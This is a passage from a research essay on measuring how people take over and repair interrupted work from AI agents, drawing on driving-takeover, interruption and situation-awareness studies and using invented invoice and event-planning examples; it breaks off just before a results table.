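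The models that found evidence best did not always continue the task best. With structured records, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ranked a close second in finding relevant lines but second to last in mean continuation score, while GPT-5.4 ranked fourth in finding lines and first in continuation.

Successors' reports also improved more than their actions did. With the structured record, the share of order tasks in which successors correctly reported the completed actions rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, averaged over the six models, but the share with no more than one address update stayed almost the same, at 95.5% and 95.3%. In one task, the record clearly showed that the agent had already changed the address, but Qwen 3.5 Plus changed it again and never submitted the report. Among the 19 tasks in which both kinds of record clearly showed the change, successors with the structured record repeated it in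 only two of 114 runs.

GPT-5.4 passed 57.9% of the tasks when it had the complete history and 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct final state. A successor with the complete history still has to work out which facts are current and what remains to be done.

### People returning to interrupted work

The closest evidence about people mostly concerns those returning to their own work. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) measured resumption lag, the time from the end of an interruption to the person's first action on the original task. In their study, 96 students played a computer game in which they supplied tanks with fuel and munitions. A radar task lasting 30 to 45 seconds interrupted each student 30 times. Students took 3.8 seconds to act after returning to the game, twice the 1.9 seconds they normally took between actions.

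Altmann and Trafton also tested whether seeing the game just before an interruption helped players resume it. The computer warned players two, four, six or eight seconds before an interruption, and either left the game on the screen or blanked it. With eight seconds' warning, players who could still see the game resumed significantly faster. Seeing it made no difference with two or four seconds' warning, and the effect across all the experiments fell just short of statistical significance (p = .060).

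Somebody who takes over from an agent may not have had that last look, because they weren't watching. The work has also changed in the meantime. Hodgetts and Jones found that people had more trouble resuming a puzzle when its visual cues had changed after the interruption. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis tested interruptions of up to a minute in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* and found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding ones. An agent may work for much longer than a minute, so these results suggest what will slow people down but not by how much.

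Resumption lag has the same weakness as response time, because the first click may only open a file. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, therefore measured edit lag, the time from a programmer's return to the first edit. They analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes. Of the sessions that included edits, only 10% had a first edit within a minute, and about 30% had none for more than half an hour.

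In more detailed records from 12 of these programmers, people made their first edit without looking elsewhere in the code in only 7.5% of sessions. When they looked around first, they visited seven places on average. They resumed faster when they went back to the code they had last edited, starting within a minute in 35% of those sessions.

Some of these programmers were probably starting a new task, and others may have been looking for a bug, so Parnin and Rugaber treat their figures as an upper limit on the time it takes to resume. The programmers were also usually returning to a project they knew, whereas someone who takes over from an agent may have to learn how the code works. The results are a reason not to treat several minutes of reading before the first change as a sign of a poor takeover.

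*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) comes closest to repeating the Handoff Debt comparison with people. The 371 programmers surveyed said they relied heavily on notes to resume work. A laboratory experiment then compared note-taking alone with two automatic records of the programmer's activity. One summarised the parts of the program the person had worked on, and the other showed snippets of code in the order the person had worked on them. Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those with notes alone.

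The participants strongly preferred the snippets, although the two records worked about equally well. An evaluator who relied on preferences alone to choose a handover record could have wrongly concluded that the snippets worked much better.

### Using the agent experiments to test people

An evaluator can reuse the basic design of KC and Budathoki's experiment. For the training day, this means freezing the folder, the mailbox and the bookings at one moment, then giving some managers only the folder and others the folder with a handover note. If managers with the note send fewer duplicate invitations, the evaluator can credit the note. The rediscovery cost is a simple difference:

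rediscovery cost = effort with files only − effort with files and record

Effort can be measured in minutes or steps, as long as the measure covers the whole takeover, including reading the record. Otherwise the manager who starts at once looks efficient, even if she later spends an hour searching for a booking reference.

The evaluator can also count repeated and undone steps, but should count repeated checks separately from repeated actions that change something, and from sound steps that the person reversed. Phoning the venue to confirm the booking is sensible, because the agent's record may be wrong or its work may contain a silent defect, but booking a second room is a mistake. KC and Budathoki told their successor agents to check important claims in the notes before relying on them, and people should get the same instruction.

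The number of tokens (pieces of text) an agent processes is a poor measure of the effort a person would need. The full logs added roughly 80,000 characters to the prompt, which would take a person about 50 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, while the notes would take less than two minutes. All three models solved the most tasks with the full log, but a tired employee is unlikely to read it and may do better with notes that leave something out.

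People also differ in what they already know about the goal. The successors in KC and Budathoki's study knew only the written problem and whatever the record contained. The manager who ordered the training day knows why she wanted it and which speaker mattered most, so she mainly needs to learn what the agent has done since. A colleague filling in for her needs to learn the goal as well. An evaluator who mixes people who already know the goal with people who don't may mistake the effect of that prior knowledge for an effect of the handover note.

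Finally, researchers can start a fresh copy of an agent from the same interruption point as often as they like, but a person who has seen the half-planned training day will remember it, so each participant should resume a given task only once. With four tasks and four kinds of record, every participant can do all the tasks, each with a different kind of record. The evaluator should rotate the pairings from person to person so that an easy task doesn't make one kind of record look good.

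### Asking questions at the takeover

A person's actions don't always show what they understood. A manager may leave the invitations alone because she knows they have gone out, or because she has forgotten about them. To tell the difference, an evaluator can ask her.

Human factors researchers have long used such questions to measure situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they imply and anticipating what will happen next. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley tested SAGAT, a technique that briefly stops a simulation to question the operator. People usually answer from memory with their displays blanked. In another technique, SPAM, they answer while the task continues and the information is still in view, and researchers also measure how quickly they answer.

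*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) examined 243 studies and found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SAGAT was more sensitive, at 94% compared with 64%, and SPAM interfered with people's work in 40% of the studies examined. Endsley devised SAGAT, so independent support matters. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which covers 14 earlier reviews, also found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and similar probes, although it noted they can be awkward to use.

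*Measuring Driver Perception* argues that stopping a simulation to ask questions tests what people recollect, which may differ from what they were aware of. This objection is stronger for agent takeovers, because a manager who can find the sent invitations in five seconds doesn't need to have memorised them. An evaluator can let participants consult the record and measure how long they take to answer, as in SPAM. Since the agent has often stopped and the work can wait, questions should interfere less than they do while someone is controlling traffic.

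The questions themselves need care. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, they should be clear, relevant to the operator's situation and free of subjective judgement, and it should be easy to tell whether an answer is right. For the training day, they might look like this:

| What the person has to recover | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed steps | Which room is booked, and for what date? | The agent's chosen room, 14 May |
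| Commitments | What time has the agent promised the speaker? | Ten o'clock |
| Failed attempts | Which venue did the agent reject, and why? | The cheaper one, because it had no step-free entrance |
| Open steps | Which arrangements are still missing? | Lunch |
| Outside effects | Who has received an invitation? | All 40 employees |

"I can't tell from this" should be an allowed answer, and for someone who has only the folder it may be the best one. A manager who realizes she doesn't know whether anyone has been invited will probably check the mailbox, but if she wrongly believes that nobody has, she will send the emails. Asking people how well they understand the situation is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008), drivers showed little insight into their own awareness or its gaps.

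The answers help an evaluator decide what went wrong. If almost everyone given a handover note can say who has been invited, but almost nobody given only the folder can, the missing record caused the duplicate emails. If a manager answers correctly but sends the invitations again, she has failed to use what she knew. Qwen made a similar error when it repeated the agent's address update.

### When the question gives a hint

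The main objection to these questions is that asking them can change what they measure. For example, a manager who is asked "Who has received an invitation?" may realize that somebody could already have one, look in the mailbox, and avoid a mistake she would otherwise have made.

*Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness* reports driving tests in which people had to anticipate hazards on the road. Freezing the test to ask questions made them worse at this by interrupting them, but better by revealing what the test was about, and the two effects appeared to cancel out. Endsley found in two earlier studies that stopping to ask questions didn't disturb performance. That suggests little net effect, but the questions could still have disrupted people and given them hints that helped about as much.

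Questions asked during a task can affect how people do it. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) found that questions influenced how inexperienced people handled traffic in a simulated air traffic control task, and that the effect depended on whether the questions concerned noticing, understanding or anticipating. Neither experiment involved AI agents. When people take over from agents, the hint a question gives is likely to matter more than the interruption, because a pause usually does little harm when the work can wait, while a single question may point to exactly the fact the person lacks.

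An evaluator can measure how much the hint in the questions helps by questioning only half of the participants, chosen at random. Suppose 30% of the managers who aren't questioned send duplicate invitations, compared with 10% of those who are. The questions would then have prevented many of the mistakes. The evaluator should take the performance score from the managers who weren't questioned and use the questioned managers' answers to explain it. This doubles the number of participants needed for the same precision, which adds many hours of testing when each takeover lasts an hour.

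The question "What has been done, and what is left to do?" should come first, because it reveals much less about the task than a question about invitations. Its answers are harder to score, since a manager may know about the deposit but not think it worth mentioning. The specific questions can follow, mixed with some about things that never happened, such as the agent booking a photographer. A question about invitations then no longer implies that the agent has sent any.

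Waiting until the manager has acted removes the hint, but by then she may have learned the answer from the consequences. If she sends the invitations and three colleagues reply that they already have one, she will answer the question about outside effects correctly even if she didn't know the answer when she took over.

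## Recovery of performance and repair of errors

The fourth premise of the argument for borrowing from driving research is that performance settles and consequences appear while the evaluator is still watching. Driving researchers often watch for a minute or less after the takeover, and even for cars, their results depend on how long they watch. A person who takes over from an AI agent can understand exactly what it did and still need time to get the work back on course, and some of the agent's errors may surface only weeks later.

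### Stabilization time in driving

To calculate stabilization time, let x be a measure such as how much the car wanders in its lane, n its normal value, r the permitted range and E the end of the observation:

stabilization time = earliest t such that |x(s) − n| ≤ r for every s from t to E

Suppose a car normally wanders by 0.20 metres under a certain driver, and researchers record these values after a takeover:

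| Seconds after the takeover | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering (metres) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The same drive has three different stabilization times, depending on the permitted range and how long the researchers watch. If the permitted range is 0.10 metres, the driver counts as stable from 20 seconds. If it is 0.05 metres, the driver counts as stable from 30 seconds when the researchers stop watching at 50 seconds, but only from 60 seconds when they stop at 70.

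Studies use various rules to decide when a driver's performance has stabilized after a takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combines two simulator experiments with 704 takeovers in total. The car drove through a town while the driver played a puzzle game on a phone, and it issued each takeover request five seconds before the automation would stop. The researchers divided the time after the takeover into short windows and called a measure stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one.

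With two-second windows, steering settled after eight seconds and speed after ten. With five-second windows, speed seemed to settle after only two seconds, when drivers had slowed down, but it changed again as they accelerated and settled after eight seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of stress or excitement, had not settled by the end of the observation.

The last observation window started only 12 seconds after the takeover, so the ten-second result for speed depends on a comparison with a single later window. The rule also detects when the average stops changing without comparing it to normal driving, so a group that settled into bad driving would count as stable. Some of the changes may have come from the route, since drivers took over once on each trip in order to park.

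Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway for the first minute after the automation switched off, and found that they took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car. During the first ten seconds, drivers made few steering corrections and the car wandered little, but both measures then rose sharply. The researchers concluded that drivers had needed about ten seconds just to resume control. Recording only those ten seconds would have missed the unsteady driving that followed.

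Merat and colleagues used graphs in five-second steps to judge when the measures had levelled off. Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers’ State and Task Performance*, wanted a method that other researchers could reproduce. For each second after the takeover, they averaged all later readings into one final point, then fitted a straight line to the readings so far and that point. They took the steady change to have ended at the second where the line fitted best. In their experiment with 38 drivers, lane position took up to 22 seconds to settle.

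This method gives a stabilization time only if a measure leaves its normal level and comes back. A driver who holds a perfect speed throughout has no stabilization time, and neither does one whose speed keeps drifting. Leaving out everyone without a value would therefore discard both the best and the worst performances. It is better to report the two groups separately, as "never disturbed" and "not yet stable".

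Other results vary even more. In three experiments by Kim and others, reviewed by Gruden and colleagues, drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control. The average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Zhang and others found that, for over five minutes, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane. These studies used different measures, roads and rules, so their results don't contradict one another, but they don't provide a general stabilization time that could be applied to AI agents.

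The calm first ten seconds have a close parallel in work with AI agents. Someone who spends the first 15 minutes reading the agent's log makes no mistakes during that time, so an evaluator who counts mistakes per minute would call this person stable from the start. The measurement should therefore also cover a period in which the person is producing work.

### Three recoveries

Once a car is steady in a free lane, there is usually nothing left to repair. But after a person takes over from an AI agent, their performance can return to normal while the agent's errors remain.

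Suppose an agent is entering 100 supplier invoices into a company's accounts and paying each one as it goes. After 60 invoices it gets stuck on a badly scanned page, and a bookkeeper takes over. She normally enters 20 invoices an hour and makes about one mistake per hundred invoices. She is slow for the first 20 minutes, then works at her usual speed and accuracy until she finishes.

What she doesn't notice is that the agent misread the decimal comma on three invoices from a German supplier. Each was for €125,00, and the agent entered and paid €12,500. Three different things can recover here:

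- **The person's performance** recovers when her speed and accuracy return to normal. This took 20 minutes.
- **The contents of the task** recover when the work itself becomes correct. Three entries in the accounts are still wrong.
- **The effects outside the task** recover when somebody undoes or contains them. The supplier still has €37,125 too much.

An evaluator who measured only stabilization time would give the bookkeeper an excellent score. If she finds the three entries the next day and corrects them, the accounts will show what the company owed, but the supplier will still have the money. A colleague might instead spend the afternoon tracing payments and phoning the bank. He would recover the money and correct the entries but finish only five more invoices, so an evaluator who measured only speed would conclude that he never recovered.

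The three results therefore need separate scores. For the contents, the evaluator can measure the share of inherited errors the person repaired and count any new errors they introduced. For the outside effects, the evaluator can measure the harm remaining at a stated time, such as the amount still missing after a week. This score should distinguish effects the person reversed from those they only kept from growing. The bookkeeper may be able to stop a payment scheduled for the evening, but if the agent has emailed a customer's bank details to the wrong person, she can only ask that person to delete them.

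### Deepest loss and preserved function

The person's own performance is the easiest of the three recoveries to plot over time. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a Resilience Stress Test, which measures how much of people's performance survives when an AI system's help becomes unreliable. The calculation starts by dividing performance at each time by performance before the change:

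p(t) = performance at time t / performance before the change

The deepest loss, D, comes from the lowest point. Preserved function, FR, comes from the average loss over K equal periods:

D = 1 − lowest p(t)

FR = 1 − (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_K) / K

The loss in each period is 1 − p, or zero if the person does better than before, so catching up later doesn't improve FR. Someone who works at half speed in the morning and one and a half times normal speed in the afternoon gets an FR of 0.75, even though they complete a full day's work.

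Liu applied the test to existing data from an experiment in which people made 30 chess decisions with advice from an AI system. For each decision, people chose a move, saw the advice and then made their final choice. In one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision.

| Decisions | Share of good final moves | Relative to baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (baseline) | 0.696 | 1.000 | 0 |
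| 21–25 | 0.208 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| 26–30 | 0.328 | 0.471 | 0.529 |

The largest loss is D = 0.701. Preserved function is FR = 1 − (0.701 + 0.529)/2 = 0.385, so people kept 38.5% of their earlier performance. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the loss came mainly from what happened after they saw it.

These figures measure how people adapt to a bad adviser. The poor advice continued until the end of the experiment, participants made the final choice throughout, and nobody had to continue or repair another's work. The results therefore don't show how quickly people recover once an agent has stopped. Liu also examined the data while developing the method, so the reanalysis is better as an illustration of the formulas than as an independent test.

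The result also depends on the baseline. When Liu averaged performance over all of the first 20 decisions instead of only the last ten of them, the baseline was lower and FR rose from 0.385 to 0.443. People's behaviour after the change was the same in both calculations.

Another difficulty is that very different recoveries can have the same FR. Take two bookkeepers over a ten-hour period:

| | Short, deep loss | Long, shallow loss |
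|---|---|---|
| Hours 1–2 | 0% of normal output | 80% |
| Hours 3–10 | 100% | 80% |
| D | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| FR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Return to 90% of normal | After two hours | Never |

The bookkeeper with the deep loss may have spent two hours studying the agent's work before entering anything. The other started immediately and never returned to normal performance. They look the same on FR alone, and the one who recovered looks worse on D alone.

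Even D and FR together don't show whether anyone is recovering. If the chess players had scored 0.328 in the first five decisions after the change and 0.208 in the next five, D and FR would be unchanged, even though performance was getting worse. An evaluator should therefore publish the performance curve, or at least the time when performance returned to a stated level and stayed there.

Liu used 90% of each person's baseline as that level. Of the 48 people in the group who had done well enough beforehand to be scored, four (8.3%) reached it in the last five decisions. With only five decisions, each one changes a person's score by 20 percentage points, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether the improvement lasted.

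Liu argues that a score such as FR = 0.8 means little without the task, the baseline, the change in the AI system and the observation period. For a takeover, the evaluator should also state what the agent did after the person stepped in. It may have stopped, or it may have kept making suggestions that the person had to resist.

### What people value in a repair

Speed and accuracy on the remaining work don't show how well somebody cleaned up an agent's mistake. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people what they value in such a clean-up. First, 20 people with programming skills read descriptions of harm caused by a computer-using agent, each with two possible recovery plans, and explained which plan they preferred and why. The researchers derived eight qualities from these explanations. Then 230 people rated plans on these qualities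 from 1 to 5 and chose between them, which produced 1,130 comparisons.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each quality affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Converting their coefficients into odds gives the following:

| Quality of the plan | Change in the odds of being chosen per extra point | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +29% | Yes |
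| Focus on the core problem | +28% | Yes |
| Comprehensiveness | −27% | Yes |
| Avoidance of new harm | +9% | No |
| Communication | +9% | No |
| Respect for the user's choices | +6% | No |
| Likelihood of success | −2% | No |
| Long-term resolution | −8% | No |

People preferred quick, targeted plans to thorough ones. They cared more about communication and respect for choice in some contexts, such as when the harm involved mental health support or access to accounts, and more about speed in others, such as urban routing.

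An evaluator should not turn these preferences directly into a score for takeovers, because the raters read descriptions of problems that somebody had already found. The bookkeeper has to find the three wrong payments, and checking all 60 of the agent's invoices is a good way to do it. A rater who knows about only one overpayment might think the same check is excessive. Oddly, a plan's likelihood of success also made almost no difference to people's choices. The ratings may overlap too much to separate their effects, but an evaluator should still measure success directly instead of relying on preference.

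Raters also disagreed a great deal. When two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values. That may explain some of the disagreement, since one person may want the damage stopped immediately and another may want compensation for it. But careless or confused ratings would also lower kappa, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The eight qualities are more useful as a list of things to record than as components of a single score.

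The same researchers built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an AI agent has to recover from harm that a computer-using agent has caused. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general Slack channel instead of a private accounting channel. In a good recovery, the recovering agent deleted the message, checked who could still open the spreadsheet, posted it in the right channel and told the people involved about the error.

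In BackBench, agents did all of the recovery, and people only compared videos of the results. The tasks also began by telling the agent that harm had occurred. BackBench therefore provides no evidence of how well a person would notice or repair the same mistakes. But an evaluator could give people the Slack task and score deleting the message separately from restricting access to the spreadsheet. Someone who only deletes the message leaves the spreadsheet open to the whole company. Neither step can undo the disclosure to colleagues who have already read the salaries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible. In those cases, the best possible score should reflect how much harm a person could still have prevented.

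People can't assume that an agent can restore everything. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that even the strongest computer-use agents in its tests were limited in their ability to restore earlier states, and that basic recovery strategies did not restore them completely. If a person delegates the repair to an agent, the evaluator should check the resulting state rather than rely on the agent's statement that it has undone the change.

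### How long to keep watching

At the end of the afternoon, a bookkeeper who left three wrong payments behind looks the same as one who left none. The difference may appear when the supplier's statement arrives at the end of the month, or when an accountant checks the books at the end of the year. A supplier who was paid too little will probably complain soon, while one who was paid too much may say nothing, so the errors that surface first are not necessarily the most serious.

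A simple calculation shows how much a short follow-up can miss. If each hidden error has a 10% chance of surfacing in any week, the expected share that has surfaced after n weeks is

share surfaced = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

This gives 34% after four weeks, 72% after 12 and 90% after 22. Real errors don't surface at a constant rate, because they tend to come to light when somebody uses the work. The evaluator should therefore list the events that could expose an error, such as a customer's reply, the next delivery or the monthly accounts, and continue the follow-up until after the ones that matter.

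Planted errors make much of this waiting unnecessary. An evaluator who put the three wrong invoices into the test can check those entries as soon as the bookkeeper finishes. The evaluator can also bring later events forward on a copy of the accounts, for instance by running the month-end procedure and comparing the supplier's statement with the recorded payments. Similarly, an evaluator can test a program by feeding it a month of orders in an hour. These methods work less well for people's reactions, because the evaluator still has to wait to see whether a customer who received an insulting email comes back.

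A longer follow-up also makes it harder to tell who made or corrected each error. In the month after the takeover, the bookkeeper's colleagues may correct some entries and spoil others, and the agent may resume work. The evaluator should save a copy of the task when the person takes over and another when the person finishes. An error in both copies is one the person inherited and left, an error only in the second arose during the takeover, and an error in neither was introduced later.

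If no errors have been found when the follow-up ends, the evaluator should report "no errors found within 30 days", since some may surface later. The fourth premise is fairly safe for a person's speed and accuracy if the session lasts long enough, and for errors that the evaluator can inspect directly. It is much less safe for effects outside the task, because the evaluator may have to stop observing before anyone discovers the harm.

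### Whether the agent can continue

People sometimes end a takeover by handing the task back to the agent. The handback rate from CowCorpus doesn't show whether the agent could continue properly with the task as the person left it.

Some of the conditions for handing control back to a car's automation are easy to check. In the motorway experiment by Merat and colleagues, the automation came back on one minute after it had switched off, provided that the car was close to the centre of its lane and moving sideways only slowly. With an agent, correcting the work done so far may not be enough. If the bookkeeper corrects the three wrong entries by hand and gives the remaining invoices back, the agent may misread the next decimal comma in the same way. It may even change her corrected entries back to €12,500.

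*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes a system that automatically decided when a two-armed robot should hand control to a human operator and when control should return to the robot. The robot learned tasks such as folding towels and packing boxes from demonstrations, and the operator could take control by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copied. To decide when to switch, the system compared the camera images and the robot's proposed next movements with those from successful demonstrations.

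The system used different tests for handing control to the operator and returning it to the robot. It compared the robot's proposals with nearby stages of the task while the robot was in control, and with every stage while the operator was in control, because the operator might have moved the task forward. Control returned to the robot only after two acceptable proposals in a row.

To test the exchange, the researchers moved a box by five centimetres so that the robot failed to grasp its lid. The right moment to return control came after the operator had restored the box and guided the gripper to the lid. They scored returns with two standard measures:

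recall = valid returns / (valid returns + missed returns)

precision = valid returns / (valid returns + extra returns)

Low recall on returns means the operator often keeps control after the robot could have continued, and low precision means control often goes back to the robot at the wrong time. The researchers compared their system with adapted versions of two earlier methods, LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger, and with a version of their own system that checked the camera images but not the proposed movements. Each had ten trials with the moved box.

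| Method | Recall for operator taking control | Recall for returning control | Precision for returning control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AutoIntervene without the movement check | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| LazyDAgger | 0.40 | 0.00 | No returns |
| RND-DAgger, short confirmation | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RND-DAgger, long confirmation | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

In four of the ten failures, LazyDAgger gave the operator control and never returned it to the robot, because the robot's proposals continued to differ from what the operator was doing. Without the movement check, AutoIntervene sometimes returned control too early, when the scene looked right again but the robot was not yet proposing the right movement. RND-DAgger used the same threshold for giving the operator control and for returning it, so control could return to the robot and go straight back to the operator.

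A perfect score in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and all of the trials used the same box and displacement. The robot's task was also physical, and a program chose when to return control, whereas in an agent takeover the person usually has to choose. The experiment is therefore useful mainly for showing that returning control needs its own score, because a method that was fairly good at recognising when the operator should take over could still be very poor at recognising when the operator should hand control back.

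An evaluator can measure the same two mistakes with an AI agent by saving copies of the work while the person is in control, perhaps every ten minutes for the invoices. The evaluator then starts the agent ten times from each copy, with a simulated bank so that no real money moves, and counts the runs in which it finishes correctly without changing the bookkeeper's corrections.

Suppose the agent succeeds in two of ten runs from the 10:00 copy and nine of ten from the 10:30 copy, which includes a new instruction about decimal commas. Handing the task back at 10:00 would be too early. If the bookkeeper waits until 11:30, she keeps the task an hour longer than the agent needed. The delay may still be reasonable, because the one run in ten that fails might send another €12,500 to the wrong account.

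## What a takeover should be compared with

Suppose a bookkeeper takes over a batch of invoices from an AI agent, finishes them in two and a half hours and leaves four wrong entries. Whether she did well depends on what would have happened otherwise. The argument for borrowing from driving research assumes, as its fifth premise, that a fair comparison condition exists. In driving studies, the obvious comparison is with people who were driving all along. Work with AI agents has at least four possible comparisons, and the same result can look good against one and bad against another.

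### Manual drivers as a control group

An experiment that compares two groups of takeover drivers, such as one with five seconds to take over and one with seven, shows which group did better but not whether either did well enough. Gold and Bengler argue that researchers have to compare the takeover with manual driving to find that out.

Drivers who take over and the manual drivers they are compared with have to face the same situation. Most importantly, the hazard has to come into view equally early for both groups. Suppose a car requests a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. On a straight, empty road, manual drivers might see that vehicle 20 seconds ahead and change lanes without hurrying. Their smooth driving would then partly reflect the 13 extra seconds they had to respond.

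Researchers can prevent this by hiding the obstacle behind another vehicle, as Gold and colleagues did with the crash on the freeway. Gold and Bengler prefer to make the obstacle appear in the simulator at the moment of the request. Some drivers may notice that it came from nowhere, which makes the simulation less believable, but both groups get the same time to act.

Staging the hazard this way makes the comparison fair, but it keeps the manual drivers from seeing trouble early, which is one of the benefits of watching the road. The experiment therefore measures how much worse people drive after automation when nobody could have seen the hazard coming. It may understate their disadvantage after automation on roads where an attentive driver would have had more warning.

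Gold and Bengler leave open whether the manual drivers should have modern assistance systems. Automatic emergency braking would probably improve the manual group's results and make the takeover group look worse by comparison. The same choice arises with AI agents. A developer in the control group could use a plain text editor, which would compare the takeover with unaided work, or the code completion and chat assistant she uses every day, which would compare it with current practice.

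This matching is harder to do with AI agents. A manual driver can reach the same point on the road as an automated car, at the same speed, but a bookkeeper who enters all the invoices herself never arrives at the agent's half-finished accounts, because she will have made different mistakes or none. An evaluator can give her the same invoices, including the awkward ones. But if the evaluator also gives her the agent's errors to find, she no longer represents someone who did the whole task herself.

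### Four comparisons for agent work

Take an invented test based on the earlier invoice example. An agent enters and pays the first 60 of 100 invoices in an hour while a bookkeeper supervises, and then it gets stuck. She takes over and finishes the work. The evaluator uses a simulated bank and saves a copy of the accounts at the moment the agent stops. Her result can then be set against four others:

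- **The whole task by hand.** Another bookkeeper enters all 100 invoices, and the evaluator times the last 40. She knows the first 60 entries because she made them. The difference mainly shows the cost of being out of the loop.
- **A fresh start.** A bookkeeper who has also watched the agent gets the 100 original invoices and an empty set of accounts. The difference shows what the agent's partial work was worth.
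- **A newcomer.** A bookkeeper who has not watched the agent gets the saved accounts and the same record of what it did. The difference shows how much familiarity the supervisor gained by watching.
- **The agent alone.** The agent continues from the saved copy without a person. The difference shows what the takeover was worth.

The results might look like this:

| Who finishes the work | Person's working time after the agent stops | Wrong entries among the 100 |
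|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who takes over | 150 minutes | 4 |
| Person doing the whole task by hand | 120 minutes (last 40 invoices only) | 1 |
| Person making a fresh start | 300 minutes | 1 |
| Newcomer with the same accounts | 170 minutes | 4 |
| Agent alone | 0 minutes | 12 |

The supervisor took 30 minutes longer over the same 40 invoices than the bookkeeper who did the whole task by hand, and her accounts contain three more wrong entries. But if those three are the agent's decimal-comma errors, the other bookkeeper never had to find them. By repeating the test with 60 correct entries, the evaluator can rule out the agent's errors as the cause of any difference that remains.

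Compared with a fresh start, the same takeover looks quick, because the supervisor needed half the time. The agent's partial work saved 150 minutes but left €37,125 in overpayments, so the time saved doesn't show whether the work was worth having. Outside a test, a bookkeeper couldn't simply start afresh, because the money would already have been paid out. The person starting afresh also needs to have watched the agent, because otherwise the comparison would mix the value of the agent's work with whatever people learn by watching.

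The newcomer took 20 minutes longer than the supervisor and left the same number of errors. The supervisor had spent an hour watching beforehand, so in this test watching took 40 minutes more than it saved. It might still have been worthwhile if it had allowed her to stop a harmful payment.

Familiarity can also do harm. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Vicente and others with 86 medical students. Some students practised diagnosis with a simulated AI system that was right in most cases but always wrong about one kind of difficult case. When they later worked without it, they were slightly more accurate on some cases than students who had practised alone, but they repeated its error on others. A single shift in how readily they gave one diagnosis could explain both results. Similarly, a bookkeeper who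 has watched an agent apply the wrong tax code all morning may keep using it, while a newcomer would look up the right one.

The takeover looks good again when compared with the agent working alone, with eight fewer wrong entries for two and a half hours of work. The agent's number of wrong entries should be an average over several runs from the same copy.

Evaluators can't work out whether takeovers help by comparing them with other tasks in ordinary logs. People often step in because something has gone wrong, so the tasks they take over are likely to end worse than the tasks an agent finishes alone, even if every takeover helps. The evaluator has to let the agent continue from the same state the person received and compare the two results.

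Since each person should do these invoices only once, running all four comparisons takes four separate groups of people, plus the agent.

An evaluator who can afford only one should choose it by the decision to be made:

- A company deciding whether to use the agent at all needs the whole task by hand, with supervision included. Here that means 210 minutes of a person's time with the agent and 300 without it.
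- A bookkeeper deciding whether to discard the agent's entries needs the fresh start.
- A company that could send stuck tasks to a separate repair team needs the newcomer.
- A company deciding whether people should step in at all needs the agent alone.

The fifth premise therefore holds for many agent tasks, but in a weaker form than for driving, because no single comparison suits every purpose. The evaluator should also choose the comparison before seeing the results, because the bookkeeper's 150 minutes can look like a success or a failure depending on which comparison is used.

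### What a poor takeover shows about the person

Finding that supervisors were slower than people who did the whole task by hand doesn't by itself show that working with agents has made the supervisors worse at their jobs. Researchers cite a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris for two different dangers of automation, that people lose track of the situation and that they may lose the skill to do the job by hand. A better record would help a bookkeeper who doesn't know which invoices the agent has paid, but a bookkeeper who has forgotten how to enter a credit note needs practice.

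*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) varied how a person and a computer shared control of a changing process. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the task than if they had been doing part of it themselves. Either kind of loss could produce that result. The experiment also predates AI agents, so it provides little evidence about taking over half-finished documents or accounts.

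More recent evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments in which researchers gave people AI help and then withdrew it. The experiments had 1,222 participants in total, all recruited online. In the first, everyone received 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and this group had to solve the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 without help.

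Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and they knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up. The second experiment repeated the first with some changes, and the third used reading comprehension questions. These were the results once nobody had help:

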